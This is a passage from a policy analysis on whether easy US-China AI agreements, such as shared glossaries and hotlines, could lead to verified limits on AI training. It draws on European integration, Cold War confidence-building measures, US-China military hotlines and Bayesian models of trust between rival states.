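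Neofunctionalists assumed that integration could eat away sovereignty leaf by leaf, like an artichoke. Hoffmann replied that an artichoke has a heart, and that governments become more watchful as the leaves come off. Successful cooperation on easy subjects could thus make leaders more guarded about hard ones. It also forces them to face questions they had agreed to leave vague. The six founding members of the European Economic Community could cut tariffs without deciding Europe's role in the Cold War, but a common foreign policy required them to decide it. Hoffmann also thought that disputes over security could spoil cooperation on welfare. If so, the premise that easy and hard subjects can be separated is at risk even after states have signed the easy agreement.

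Hoffmann's argument weakens the case for linkage as much as the case for easy agreements first. If the United States considers its lead in AI vital, it will not limit its AI training in exchange for a Chinese concession on trade. China would have to offer something equally vital, most obviously a matching limit of its own that the United States could verify.

Events in the 1960s seemed to prove Hoffmann right. Haas had predicted in 1958 that a political community would emerge before the end of the Economic Community's twelve-year transitional period. In 1965 the Commission tied a plan for financing farm policy to greater powers for itself and the European Parliament. President Charles de Gaulle responded by withdrawing France's representatives from the Council of Ministers for about seven months, in the "empty chair" crisis. France returned with what amounted to a veto on matters it considered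 very important.

Haas twice declared neofunctionalism "obsolescent" in the 1970s. Ruggie and colleagues say the simple explanation is de Gaulle. Haas also decided that the theory had paid too little attention to the world outside Europe, and that scholars should study interdependence more widely. Critics had meanwhile noticed that spillover seemed to depend on favorable conditions. When growth slowed in the 1970s, governments became defensive and were often unwilling to agree on a common solution.

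Scholars still disagree about whether Haas thought spillover was automatic. Niemann and Schmitter find that he originally treated it as more or less automatic. Ruggie and colleagues consider this a misreading and stress that he left the timing open. If Ruggie and colleagues are right, de Gaulle's actions did not refute the theory, but the theory is also less useful to anyone who needs a result by a certain date.

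### A European army before a common market

European integration began with a demanding agreement. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Coal and Steel treaty in April 1951, less than six years after the war. It gave a High Authority, independent of the member governments, power over two industries that any of them would need to fight a war. Jean Monnet, the French planner behind the scheme, wanted to remove the risk of another war between France and Germany. The treaty was a much deeper commitment than a shared glossary of AI terms would be. Ruggie and colleagues mention two things that helped. Monnet had the American government's support, and coal and steel were declining industries whose troubles the six countries could handle at lower cost together.

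The six attempted a still harder agreement almost at once. After the Korean War broke out in June 1950, the United States wanted West Germany to rearm. France responded in October by proposing a European army that would include German soldiers without restoring a German national army. The six governments signed the treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952. On 30 August 1954, the French National Assembly voted by 319 to 264 to end its debate without approving the treaty, which ended the project.

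The High Authority had been running coal and steel for two years when the French Assembly rejected a shared army. These dates do not support Ruggie and colleagues' description of coal and steel as a second-best route that Monnet took after military unification had failed. The vote also shows that two years of joint management had not persuaded enough deputies to share an army. This is only weak evidence against carry-over, because neofunctionalists expect habits and loyalties to take much longer than that to change.

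Cooperation on easier subjects also survived the defeat. The foreign ministers of the six met at Messina in June 1955, nine months after the vote, and turned to economics. Their governments signed the Treaties of Rome in March 1957, creating the European Economic Community and a separate community for atomic energy. Negotiators who want to try for AI limits early can cite this case to those who fear that failure would make all other agreements impossible.

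But Western Europe could fail to agree and still be protected, because the United States was already committed to defending it through NATO. West Germany joined the alliance in May 1955. As part of the same settlement, it promised not to manufacture nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and it recovered most of its sovereignty. Governments reached this hard agreement by linking issues and relying on an outside guarantee, with little help from the coal and steel institutions. American forces reassured France about Germany, and both countries about the Soviet Union. The six members of the coal and steel community could then negotiate tariffs as allies. No third power could protect the United States and China from each other while they moved from agreeing on terminology to agreeing on limits for AI training.

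### From Rome to the euro

With the United States handling much of the security problem, economic cooperation advanced far. The six completed their customs union ahead of schedule. After the slow years of the 1970s, the members signed the Single European Act in 1986 and set out to complete a single market by the end of 1992. Haas's account fits this period well. Large companies campaigned for common rules, the Commission drafted and promoted the programme, and the free movement of people then led governments to cooperate on asylum and policing.

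Hooghe and Marks (2019), in *Grand theories of European integration in the twenty first century*, explain that neofunctionalists expect integration to follow a jagged path, with crises that can delay it without changing its long-term direction. This expectation fits the European record reasonably well, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, since any period of stagnation could turn out to be a delay.

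The euro is the best example of economic cooperation spreading to something close to the core of the state. At Maastricht in December 1991, EU leaders agreed to give up their national currencies, an idea that governments had rejected several times. Functional pressure played a part, because exchange-rate changes hinder trade within a single market. But German reunification in 1990 had also made the other governments anxious to tie Germany more closely to its neighbours. Ruggie and colleagues count this in favour of Haas, because governments dealt with a traditional worry about power by integrating further.

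The same facts partly support Hoffmann. Concern about German power made the currency urgent, and the habit of cooperation alone had not been enough in earlier attempts. On either reading, leaders could use institutions built over the previous decades when the shock came. Early AI agreements might likewise do little to create the political will for a limit, but make it easier to act once an accident or a rival's breakthrough has created that will. However, it took forty years to get from the Coal and Steel treaty to Maastricht, which is less encouraging if AI limits are urgent.

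### Failing forward

The euro also gave rise to a theory of how weak agreements become stronger. In *Failing Forward*, Jones, Kelemen and Meunier (2016) argue that governments that want different things settle on the least that all of them can accept. The resulting institution has gaps, which help to cause a crisis. Governments then strengthen the institution rather than dismantle it, but again only by the least they can agree on, which leaves new gaps that help to cause the next crisis.

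In the euro's case, members shared a currency and a central bank but kept separate budgets, with weak rules on deficits. Banks could operate across borders, but national authorities remained responsible for supervising and rescuing them. After the American subprime crisis damaged those banks, some governments could not save them without risking their own insolvency, and capital fled from the weaker economies to the stronger ones. EU leaders responded with a series of stopgaps, including a rescue fund and common supervision of banks. Many of them knew these measures would not be enough, but each one left the EU with more authority than before.

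Jones and colleagues call the economic consequences of the process "catastrophic" for citizens of many of the worst-hit countries. They also warn that a union that seems permanently in crisis loses public support.

In a second *Failing forward* article (2021), Jones, Kelemen and Meunier argue that the pattern is most likely when a crisis affects many members, is unfamiliar and threatens the survival of the existing arrangements. It is also more likely when EU institutions already have some powers in the area, and so can ask for more, and when retreat would be damaging. Even governments that had little patience with Greece preferred to keep it in the euro because nobody knew what would happen if it left.

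The article introduces a collection in which several contributors disagree with the theory or qualify it. Martin Rhodes argues that EU leaders went well beyond the lowest common denominator in their response to the COVID-19 pandemic, so a crisis can produce a good agreement without a series of bad ones first. David Howarth and Lucia Quaglia find that the financial side of the same response was too small and officially temporary, much as the theory predicts.

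Other contributors describe crises that did not lead to progress. Cassandra Emmons and Tommaso Pavone argue that the EU "failed to fail forward" when the governments of Hungary and Poland undermined the rule of law, because opponents of stronger action found persuasive reasons to do nothing. Lisa Conant shows that gaps in the rules on EU citizenship led to court rulings that deepened integration by extending citizens' rights, but that the backlash in Britain helped the campaign to leave the EU win.

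Jones and colleagues accept that failing forward is only one pattern among several, so it is risky to defend a weak agreement by arguing that a crisis will improve it. The euro's history is easy to describe as progress because its members stayed in.

### Defence cooperation up to 2026

EU institutions have had the fewest powers in defence, and integration has moved most slowly there. The EU began running missions abroad in 2003, and in 2021 its members created the European Peace Facility, a fund outside the ordinary budget that later helped pay for weapons sent to Ukraine. Julian Bergmann and Patrick Müller, in the same collection, attribute part of this progress to lessons from earlier missions. This looks like spillover, though from small military tasks to somewhat larger ones, and governments kept control throughout.

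Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and President Trump's threats to abandon Europe have since weakened the old explanation that Europeans did not integrate their defences because they did not need to. In May 2025, EU governments agreed to borrow up to €150 billion together and lend it to members for military purchases. Brussels Signal's *Crises and capabilities* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the two shocks have still not produced collective rearmament or consolidated Europe's forces. It overlooks the loan scheme when it describes the EU's joint credit rating as an untapped resource, but it is right about consolidation. Members now share some of the financing and buying of weapons, but each still commands its own troops. More than seventy years after the French vote, Europe has no common army like the one the six governments agreed to in 1952.

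Hoffmann's distinction therefore still holds, but in a weaker form. Cooperation has extended to the industrial and financial side of defence, which resembles the economic work the EU already knew how to do, but not to the decision to send soldiers to war.

### Which conditions hold between rival AI powers

Haas (1961) asked in *International Integration* whether techniques from Luxembourg, Paris and Brussels would also work in Accra, Bangkok and Cairo, or at the United Nations in New York. According to Ruggie and colleagues, his answer was that integration in other regions would follow its own impulses and would not confirm a universal law. Haas then examined more than forty years of labour conventions from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a global body to which both the United States and the Soviet Union belonged, and found few of the effects the theory predicted. The ILO is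 a closer comparison for AI than the Coal and Steel Community, whose members were six neighbouring democracies on the same side of the Cold War.

| What helps cooperation spread | Western Europe | United States and China on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Linked sectors | Strong: coal and transport, open borders and visas | Strong for some agreements, weak for others |
| Groups that gain and ask for more | Companies trading across borders | Few, and with less freedom to lobby in China |
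| A body with its own agenda | High Authority, then Commission | None with authority over both |
| Protection from outside | NATO and the United States | None |
| High cost of retreat | Very high for the euro | Low for voluntary measures |

Links between issues are the most promising of these conditions because negotiators can partly create them. Suppose both governments agree to test every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the lower end of the range in the GCSP article. Each will soon want to know whether the other has declared all such models, which creates pressure for records of chips and large training runs. A training limit would need the same records. A hotline creates much less of this pressure because it works about equally well whether or not anyone limits training. Even the testing agreement creates pressure only for verification, not for the training limit itself.

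It is harder to see who would lobby for more cooperation on AI. The Round Table's companies wanted one set of rules because they sold across Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so matching American and Chinese rules would save them little there. But companies from both countries compete for customers elsewhere, which gives them some interest in common tests. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are pressing for international cooperation because they fear what AI may do, not because an earlier agreement persuaded them.

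Haas also assumed that interest groups could influence their governments. Ruggie and colleagues explain that Haas saw pluralist democracies as the most favorable setting for cooperation, but allowed that other political systems might have equivalents. Chinese ministries, companies and research institutes might play a similar role in AI policy, but they could not campaign against a decision by the party leadership. Regular meetings between officials could build expertise and working relationships, but each side would begin by distrusting the most important other member of the committee.

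The United States and China could set up a small joint office to maintain definitions and keep incident records. Its staff would learn where the agreement worked badly and could propose repairs. This would be a weak start to cultivated spillover. The Commission had legal powers and could look for allies among six governments, whereas an office answering to only two would stop working as soon as either lost patience with it. Such an office could also provoke a reaction like the empty chair crisis, when France walked out over an attempt to expand the powers of officials it had helped to appoint.

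An incomplete AI agreement might still fail forward. If a reporting scheme missed a serious accident because it did not cover systems in use inside laboratories, the two governments could extend it to those systems. They could also abandon the scheme. Shoker and colleagues see easy exit as an advantage of voluntary measures, but it also means that nothing comparable to the cost of leaving the euro would keep the parties together after a failure.

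Failing forward also requires that governments survive each crisis with time to bargain again. EU leaders had years to repair the euro. If a gap in an AI agreement let someone build a system that nobody could control, governments might have no chance to repair the agreement.

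## Confidence-building measures in the Cold War and between the United States and China

The United States and the Soviet Union had no outside power to protect them from each other and no common body like the European Commission. They still made a series of easy agreements between 1963 and 1986, and by the end of 1990 they had signed treaties that required deep cuts in their missiles and tanks. Their case is probably the best historical test of whether easy agreements between rivals help to produce hard ones.

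### What the measures do

Military confidence-building measures either give a rival information about military activity or set rules for how forces behave when they meet. Arms control in the narrow sense limits the forces themselves, for instance by capping the number of tanks. The term is also used more broadly. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, calls the 1963 hotline the first bilateral arms control agreement between the superpowers, although it limited no weapons. A few measures fall between the two categories, such as a rule against holding a very large exercise without two years' notice, which restricts what an army does but not its size.

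Such measures help a government avoid mistaking an exercise or an accident for an attack, or dismissing preparations for an attack as an exercise. Advance notice of exercises helps with both. Suppose that one in every hundred large troop concentrations is the start of an attack, and that states have promised to announce their exercises. They announce 95% of real exercises, while an attacker, wanting to keep the surprise, announces a sham exercise 20% of the time. About 0.2% of announced concentrations would then be attacks, compared with about 14% of unannounced ones.

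These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much depends on routine compliance. If states announce only half of their real exercises, the figure for an unannounced concentration falls from 14% to 1.6%, so a missing announcement gives little warning. Sham announcements are a problem in either case, and dealing with them requires observers or inspectors.

### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sometimes took many hours to arrive. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the idea of a direct line to the strategist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, who suggested it to American officials in 1958. Both governments had made formal proposals by mid-1962, but their talks stalled until the missile crisis frightened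 them. They signed the agreement on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. Even an agreement that required so little of either government needed a crisis to create demand for it. The partial nuclear test ban followed within weeks of the signing, but the hotline deserves little credit for it, because the ban came out of the same crisis and out of talks that had begun in 1958.

The governments chose a teletype, which sends written text, rather than a telephone because they wanted leaders to have time to think and feared outbursts and bad translation.

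The Six-Day War of June 1967 between Israel and its Arab neighbours was the first of 11 known episodes in which Washington or Moscow used the hotline during the Cold War. Neither used it from 12 May to 4 June, while the crisis grew. Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin and President Johnson then exchanged 19 messages in six days. On 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, Johnson told Kosygin about the attack and Kosygin passed the information to Egypt, which was the kind of use the hotline's designers had in mind. Two days later, Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting. According to Miller, Johnson responded by ordering the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. The leaders then exchanged six messages in little more than three hours, in which the Americans reported that Israel had accepted a ceasefire.

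A fast channel can also be dangerous, because leaders can make decisions before their slower sources of information report back. While Kosygin and Johnson were writing to each other, a KGB officer arranged lunch with an American official to find out how Washington would react to Soviet intervention. Simon and Simon point out that the answer would have come too late to influence Moscow.

Later leaders also used the hotline to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger wrote that he sent a message over it during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan "to keep up the pressure". Schelling had hoped the hotline would be the first of many preparations for calming crises, but in 1984 he complained that few had followed.

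### Rules for warships

In the 1960s American and Soviet forces regularly harassed each other at sea by flying low over ships, bumping hulls, and staging mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes over an American carrier and then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew. The United States had proposed talks about such incidents that March. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By then the two governments had been negotiating over nuclear weapons in the SALT talks for a year, so in this case the harder negotiation started first.

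The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the Moscow summit on 25 May 1972, a day before they signed the first SALT agreements there. Smith explains in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that the negotiations took only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs dealt with practical questions away from political attention. The agreement required ships to keep well clear of each other and stay out of the way of carriers launching aircraft. Crews could not simulate attacks or shine searchlights at another ship's bridge. The navies also agreed to warn of dangerous activities, usually three to five days ahead, to exchange information about incidents through naval attachés, and to meet every year.

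Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, reports that incidents fell from about 100 to 40 a year within two years. A general thaw in relations may explain part of that drop. Relations had cooled by April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. That month, American officials accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules eight times around one landing ship, the USS Harlan County. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that the head of the US Navy then considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that Moscow could then call the agreement broken, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The Americans went to Moscow two weeks later but declined the usual lavish entertainment. Their hosts were annoyed and kept reminding them that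 the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The reviews continued after the Soviet Union collapsed, and American and Russian officers were still holding them in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). This is strong evidence that rivals can keep a technical agreement separate from their other disputes. It is much weaker evidence for carry-over, because no treaty limiting surface warships followed. When the superpowers agreed on large cuts, they reduced missiles and ground forces but left out their fleets.

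### From Helsinki to Stockholm

Confidence-building measures on land became stricter over eleven years. The Soviet Union had wanted a European security conference since 1954, mainly to confirm the continent's post-war borders. The NATO countries agreed to attend on several conditions, including the start of separate talks on reducing forces in Central Europe. The conference ended in August 1975, when 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act. The Act provided for advance notice of large military manoeuvres. The smaller European countries had pressed for this, according to an American government paper in the Ford Library.

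| | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises to announce | Over 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Observers | Host decides whether to invite them | Host must invite them from 17,000 troops |
| Soviet territory covered | 250 km from its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| Inspection | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal |
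| Status | Voluntary | Politically binding |

States followed the Helsinki rules selectively. According to Wolfgang Richter's article for the OSCE, the organisation that grew out of the conference, states announced 72 large manoeuvres between 1975 and 1986. Foreign observers attended 47 of them, under tight restrictions. Meanwhile the superpowers quarrelled over Afghanistan, martial law in Poland, human rights and new missiles in Europe. Two follow-up conferences produced no new measures, though at the second, in Madrid, states agreed to hold another in Stockholm.

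That conference opened in January 1984. According to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986), delegates spent the first eighteen months arguing about its purpose. The Soviet Union wanted general declarations, and NATO wanted detailed measures. A substantial agreement looked possible only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union indicated it would accept inspections on its territory.

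A state that doubted another's compliance could name an area and send up to four inspectors. The host had 24 hours to reply, and had to admit the inspectors within 36 hours of the request and give them 48 hours to inspect on the ground or from the air. States also promised not to hold exercises of more than 40,000 troops unless they had listed them in the previous year's calendar. For exercises of more than 75,000, they had to give notice a year before that.

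*Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, concludes that under the accord no state could mass its forces without facing prompt inspection. This slightly overstates the accord's effect, because inspectors could not enter military installations or other restricted sites, and a country that had accepted three inspections in a calendar year could refuse any more until the next. But the accord would have made it far harder for an army preparing to invade to pass off its movements as training.

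### Three explanations for the treaties

The hard agreements came soon afterwards. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty by mid-1991. In November 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, and also capped artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters.

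Supporters of easy agreements first can point out that notice of manoeuvres came before inspections, and inspections before disarmament. The Helsinki measures clearly contributed to the Stockholm ones, because the Stockholm negotiators set out to improve them and had a decade of experience with their faults. But both were confidence-building measures, and the link from these to disarmament is less clear. The INF negotiations opened in 1981, before the Stockholm conference, and the Soviet delegation walked out in 1983, eight years after Helsinki.

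Another explanation is that a political change in Moscow produced both the later measures and the treaties. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and wanted to reduce the cost of the military contest. Eighteen months later, in Stockholm, the Soviet Union agreed to inspections, and the INF Treaty followed fifteen months after that. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for NATO to do the same. A country that makes cuts on its own no longer treats the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Richter, who draws lessons for present-day Europe, also thinks governments could strengthen and carry out the early measures only once they had a general understanding on détente.

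The talks on reducing forces in Central Europe help to separate these explanations. NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated in Vienna from October 1973 to February 1989 without producing a treaty, although the Helsinki measures were in effect for more than thirteen of those years. If modest cooperation on exercises had been enough to build trust for cuts, it should have done so in that time. The CFE negotiations opened in Vienna in March 1989 and took only twenty months. By the time they finished, communist governments across Eastern Europe had fallen and the Warsaw Pact was disintegrating. Political change explains the difference far better than another year or two of announced manoeuvres.

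The failed talks are less damaging to the case for stronger measures. One of the main obstacles in Vienna was a dispute over how many troops the Warsaw Pact had in the region, with Western estimates roughly 150,000 higher than Eastern figures. NATO learned about exercises from the Helsinki notices, but not about the soldiers who stayed in their barracks, so years of notices could not settle the troop count needed for the later limit.

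Inspection practice and machinery may still have carried over from the confidence-building measures to the treaties, even if trust did not. The timing is consistent with this, since American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, a little over three months before the leaders signed the INF Treaty. That treaty went much further, with inspectors stationed outside a missile plant in each country for up to thirteen years. Richter adds that the first observations under the Stockholm rules confirmed that states were complying, and that contact between officers helped to build trust. But the same Soviet leadership accepted both kinds of inspection within a short time, and it might have accepted the treaty inspections without the earlier ones.

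There is firmer evidence that later agreements reused existing institutions. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that exchanged information around the clock. Advocates had presented the centers as an extension of the hotline. Miller notes that the centers came to carry all the notifications that the arms control treaties required. Negotiators of each new treaty could use an existing office with trained staff and working lines instead of designing a new one.

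Gorbachev's change of policy seems to have largely determined when the treaties came, while the earlier measures probably made them easier to write and carry out. That benefit depended on the change of policy, which the measures had little part in causing.

### Channels between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States began to build similar channels in 1998. In January their defence ministries signed an agreement to consult regularly on safety at sea, but it did not contain detailed rules like those of 1972. In April the two governments announced a telephone link between their presidents. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) lists later measures: a defence telephone link in 2008, memoranda on major military activities and safe encounters in 2014, video calls in 2015, a cybercrime hotline in 2016 and a working group on crisis communications in 2020.

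On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about seventy miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held them for eleven days. The maritime agreement was by then more than three years old. Officials did hold a special meeting under it to discuss the collision, but Pedrozo dates that meeting to September, long after the crisis had ended. Relations between the two militaries broke down for nearly two years, according to the news site Space War.

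Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline during the spy balloon* (2023) explains how the 2008 link works. One side requests a call, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond. David Sedney, who negotiated the system for the Pentagon, recalled that Chinese staff answered test calls and accepted holiday greetings. If an American raised anything sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders and did not call back, and years of successful routine calls did not change this.

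The results in actual crises, as Fortune and Freeman and McFarland report them, are mostly poor:

| Crisis | What happened when Washington called |
|---|---|
| American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
| Aircraft collision, 2001 | The foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| Chinese vessels surround an American surveillance ship, 2009 | The phone rang unanswered, and officials talked about 24 hours later |
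| Chinese fears of an American attack before the US election, 2020 | The call succeeded, and General Mark Milley reassured his counterpart |
| House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | US defence leaders could not reach their counterparts |
| Shooting down of a Chinese balloon, February 2023 | Defence Minister Wei Fenghe declined the call |

China's defence ministry said it had refused the 2023 call because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. Washington also withheld contact to show displeasure, cancelling a visit to Beijing by Secretary of State Antony Blinken over the balloon. Even outside emergencies, the American commander in the Indo-Pacific had tried to contact his Chinese counterparts every month for a year and a half without a reply, according to Semafor's *Beijing and DC’s military honchos aren't talking, and that's worrying*.

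Freeman and McFarland observe that China is often willing to negotiate new channels after a crisis, when doing so helps repair relations. In November 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced another set of military channels after meeting his Chinese counterpart. Signing such an agreement is therefore poor evidence that a government intends to use the channels. In more than 25 years, these agreements have not led to any treaty limiting Chinese or American forces, although China's much smaller nuclear arsenal gave it a separate reason to refuse limits.

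### Why Moscow answered and Beijing often did not

The most important difference is what each government wanted at sea. Pedrozo points out that the Soviet Union, like the United States, wanted its navy to go anywhere, including close to the other's coast. Both expected their ships to keep meeting and wanted these encounters to be safe, which made this a coordination problem. China objects to American surveillance near its shores and wants it to stop. Danger discourages these missions, so rules that make them safer also make them easier to continue. Chinese leaders therefore see hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders", in the phrase Freeman and McFarland use. The same text can be easier for some rivals to agree on than for others.

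Pedrozo opposed copying the 1972 agreement for other reasons too. A similar agreement would have covered only the American and Chinese navies, while most of the Chinese vessels that harassed American ships between 2005 and 2009 belonged to civilian agencies. He also worried that it would give China's navy more prestige than it deserved. Soviet admirals had valued the recognition that came with the 1972 agreement, so they had a reason to maintain it.

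The Washington–Moscow hotline also connected leaders who had the authority to decide what to do. In the Chinese system, an officer who answers an American call has no authority to say anything useful until the top leadership has settled its position, which can take days. The officer may also be suspected of foreign influence. Freeman and McFarland relay a suggestion from the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a written channel on which staff could confirm that they had received a message without replying to it. This would not produce a negotiation, but the sender would know that the warning had arrived.

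The call in 2020 succeeded under the same system. Beijing thought an American attack might be close and urgently wanted to know whether it was. After the balloon incident, it expected only an American explanation of something it wanted to condemn. A government would probably treat a warning line for AI incidents the same way, answering when it needed news of a danger and hesitating when the caller wanted an explanation.

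In *A Crisis in Communication*, Chen (2023) argues that the two countries need a foundation of trust before the line can work reliably. The usual argument for easy agreements is the reverse, that opening a channel helps build trust. The Cold War does not fully support Chen's view. Kosygin and Johnson used their hotline in 1967 despite having little trust in each other, and American and Soviet admirals kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They used these channels because each side needed something from the other, such as news of a ceasefire or a promise that the other side's pilots would stop making mock attacks.

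## What keeping an easy agreement reveals about a partner

People who disagree about whether trust must come before a hotline or can grow out of one often don't say what they mean by trust. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd defines it as one state's estimate of the probability that another would rather return its cooperation than exploit it. A friendly meeting builds trust in this sense only if it raises that estimate.

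### Two kinds of state

Kydd assumes that states are either trustworthy or untrustworthy, and that each knows its own kind but not the other's. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate his model with these payoffs. Either kind of state gets 0 if neither side cooperates and −1 if it cooperates and its partner cheats. A trustworthy state gets 2 if both sides cooperate and 1 if it cheats a cooperating partner. An untrustworthy state gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it cheats a cooperating partner, so it does better by cheating whatever its partner does.

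More trust makes a trustworthy state more willing to cooperate, because two trustworthy states are in a coordination game. For an untrustworthy state, as in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, confidence in a partner only makes cheating more tempting. With these payoffs, a trustworthy state will cooperate in a single round if it thinks its partner is more than 50% likely to be trustworthy and expects a trustworthy partner to cooperate. Two trustworthy states can still fail to cooperate, because each also has to worry that the other doesn't trust it and will defect out of fear.

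### What a shared glossary can and cannot show

Suppose a government thinks there is a 0.30 probability that its rival is trustworthy. It is considering a hard agreement, such as a verified limit on AI training. Signing is worth 3 if the rival complies and −4 if the rival cheats, and staying out is worth 0. If p is the probability that the rival is trustworthy, signing has a higher expected value than staying out when 3p is greater than 4(1 − p), which means p has to be above 4/7, or about 0.57.

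The two governments start with a glossary of AI incidents, and both use it faithfully for years. An untrustworthy state would have done the same as a trustworthy one, because it had nothing to gain by using different words. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the probability that a partner is trustworthy therefore stays at 0.30.

A costly step, which a state intending to cheat later would find more expensive than a state intending to comply, has a different effect. If 90% of trustworthy states and 30% of untrustworthy ones would take it, trust rises to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.21), or 0.56. The government should still just barely refuse to sign. A second step of the same kind takes trust well past the threshold:

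| What the rival does | Trustworthy states that would do it | Untrustworthy states that would do it | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the glossary | 100% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Takes a costly step | 90% | 30% | 0.56 |
| Takes a second, independent costly step | 90% | 30% | 0.79 |

The second step has to be independent of the first. If every state that opened one data centre would also open another on the same terms, the second opening would leave trust at 0.56.

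The result depends on the ratio between the two percentages, not on how many states take the step. For a single step to lift trust from 0.30 to the threshold, it has to be about 3.1 times as common among trustworthy states as among untrustworthy ones. A long record of keeping an easy agreement is a poor substitute for such a step. Suppose that in any year 99% of trustworthy states and 97% of untrustworthy ones would keep the agreement. Even if each year counted as fresh evidence, the government would need about 56 years of compliance to reach the threshold. A breach would be more informative than a year of compliance, since it would lower trust from 0.30 to about 0.13.

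A state asked to take a step that requires sacrifice also risks being wrongly distrusted if it refuses. In the example, when a rival refuses the first such step, its trust rating falls from 0.30 to 0.06, although one trustworthy state in ten would refuse for reasons of its own.

### Costly enough, but not too costly

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. They are likely to be more willing, because both kinds of state lose equally if a partner cheats them, but only untrustworthy states also give up a gain by not cheating.

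Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that suitable steps exist. They argue that a step safe enough for a frightened state to take is also easy enough for a cheater to imitate. Kydd replies that some intermediate step always works, however low trust is at the start.

Yoder and Haynes' payoffs show how large that step has to be. Two states face the same choice twice, and the first round is worth a fraction *a* of the second. Each state has trust *t* in the other. An untrustworthy state that cheats at once gains 2*ta* on average and nothing afterwards, because its partner stops cooperating. If it complies first and cheats in the second round, it gains (2*t* − 1)*a* in the first round and 2*t* in the second. Cheating at once is therefore at least as good when *a* is 2*t* or more. A similar comparison shows that a trustworthy state with trust below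 0.5 will risk complying as long as *a* is no more than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). Between these limits, compliance in the first round fully identifies a trustworthy state.

| Initial trust | Smallest first step that works, relative to the second | Largest first step that works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 40% | 67% |
| 0.30 | 60% | 150% |

There is always a range, as Kydd says, but it is very narrow when trust is low. Governments would have to land within that range without knowing exactly how much the other side trusts them or how much it values the later agreement. In the laboratory, Yoder and Haynes' players cooperated much less often than the model predicts. When trust is 0.30, the first step also has to be more than half as important as the second, and hardly anyone would consider a hotline more than half as important as a limit on training.

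Some sacrifices expose a state to its rival less than disarming first would. In the late 1980s, Soviet leaders freed dissidents and let many more Jews emigrate, and American officials took this as evidence that Soviet aims were changing. The United States could do little to exploit either policy. A law that slows a state's own AI laboratories is also a domestic policy, but it is closer to disarming first because a rival that kept racing would benefit directly.

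*Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* argues that a leader's mere statement of intent can be credible if companies under strong competitive pressure make expensive adjustments because they expect cooperation. For example, if a president announced a training limit and chip buyers cancelled orders in response, a president who planned to cheat would have less computing power to do it with. The announcement would reveal little if companies didn't believe it and kept their orders.

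### Complying now to cheat later

The 30% figure for untrustworthy states depends on what they expect to happen next. More of them will take a burdensome step if they know it will lead to a training limit they can gain from breaking. If the share rises from 30% to 60%, the same step raises trust only to 0.39. Supporters who advertise the benefits of the final agreement in a sequence may therefore weaken the evidence that the early steps provide.

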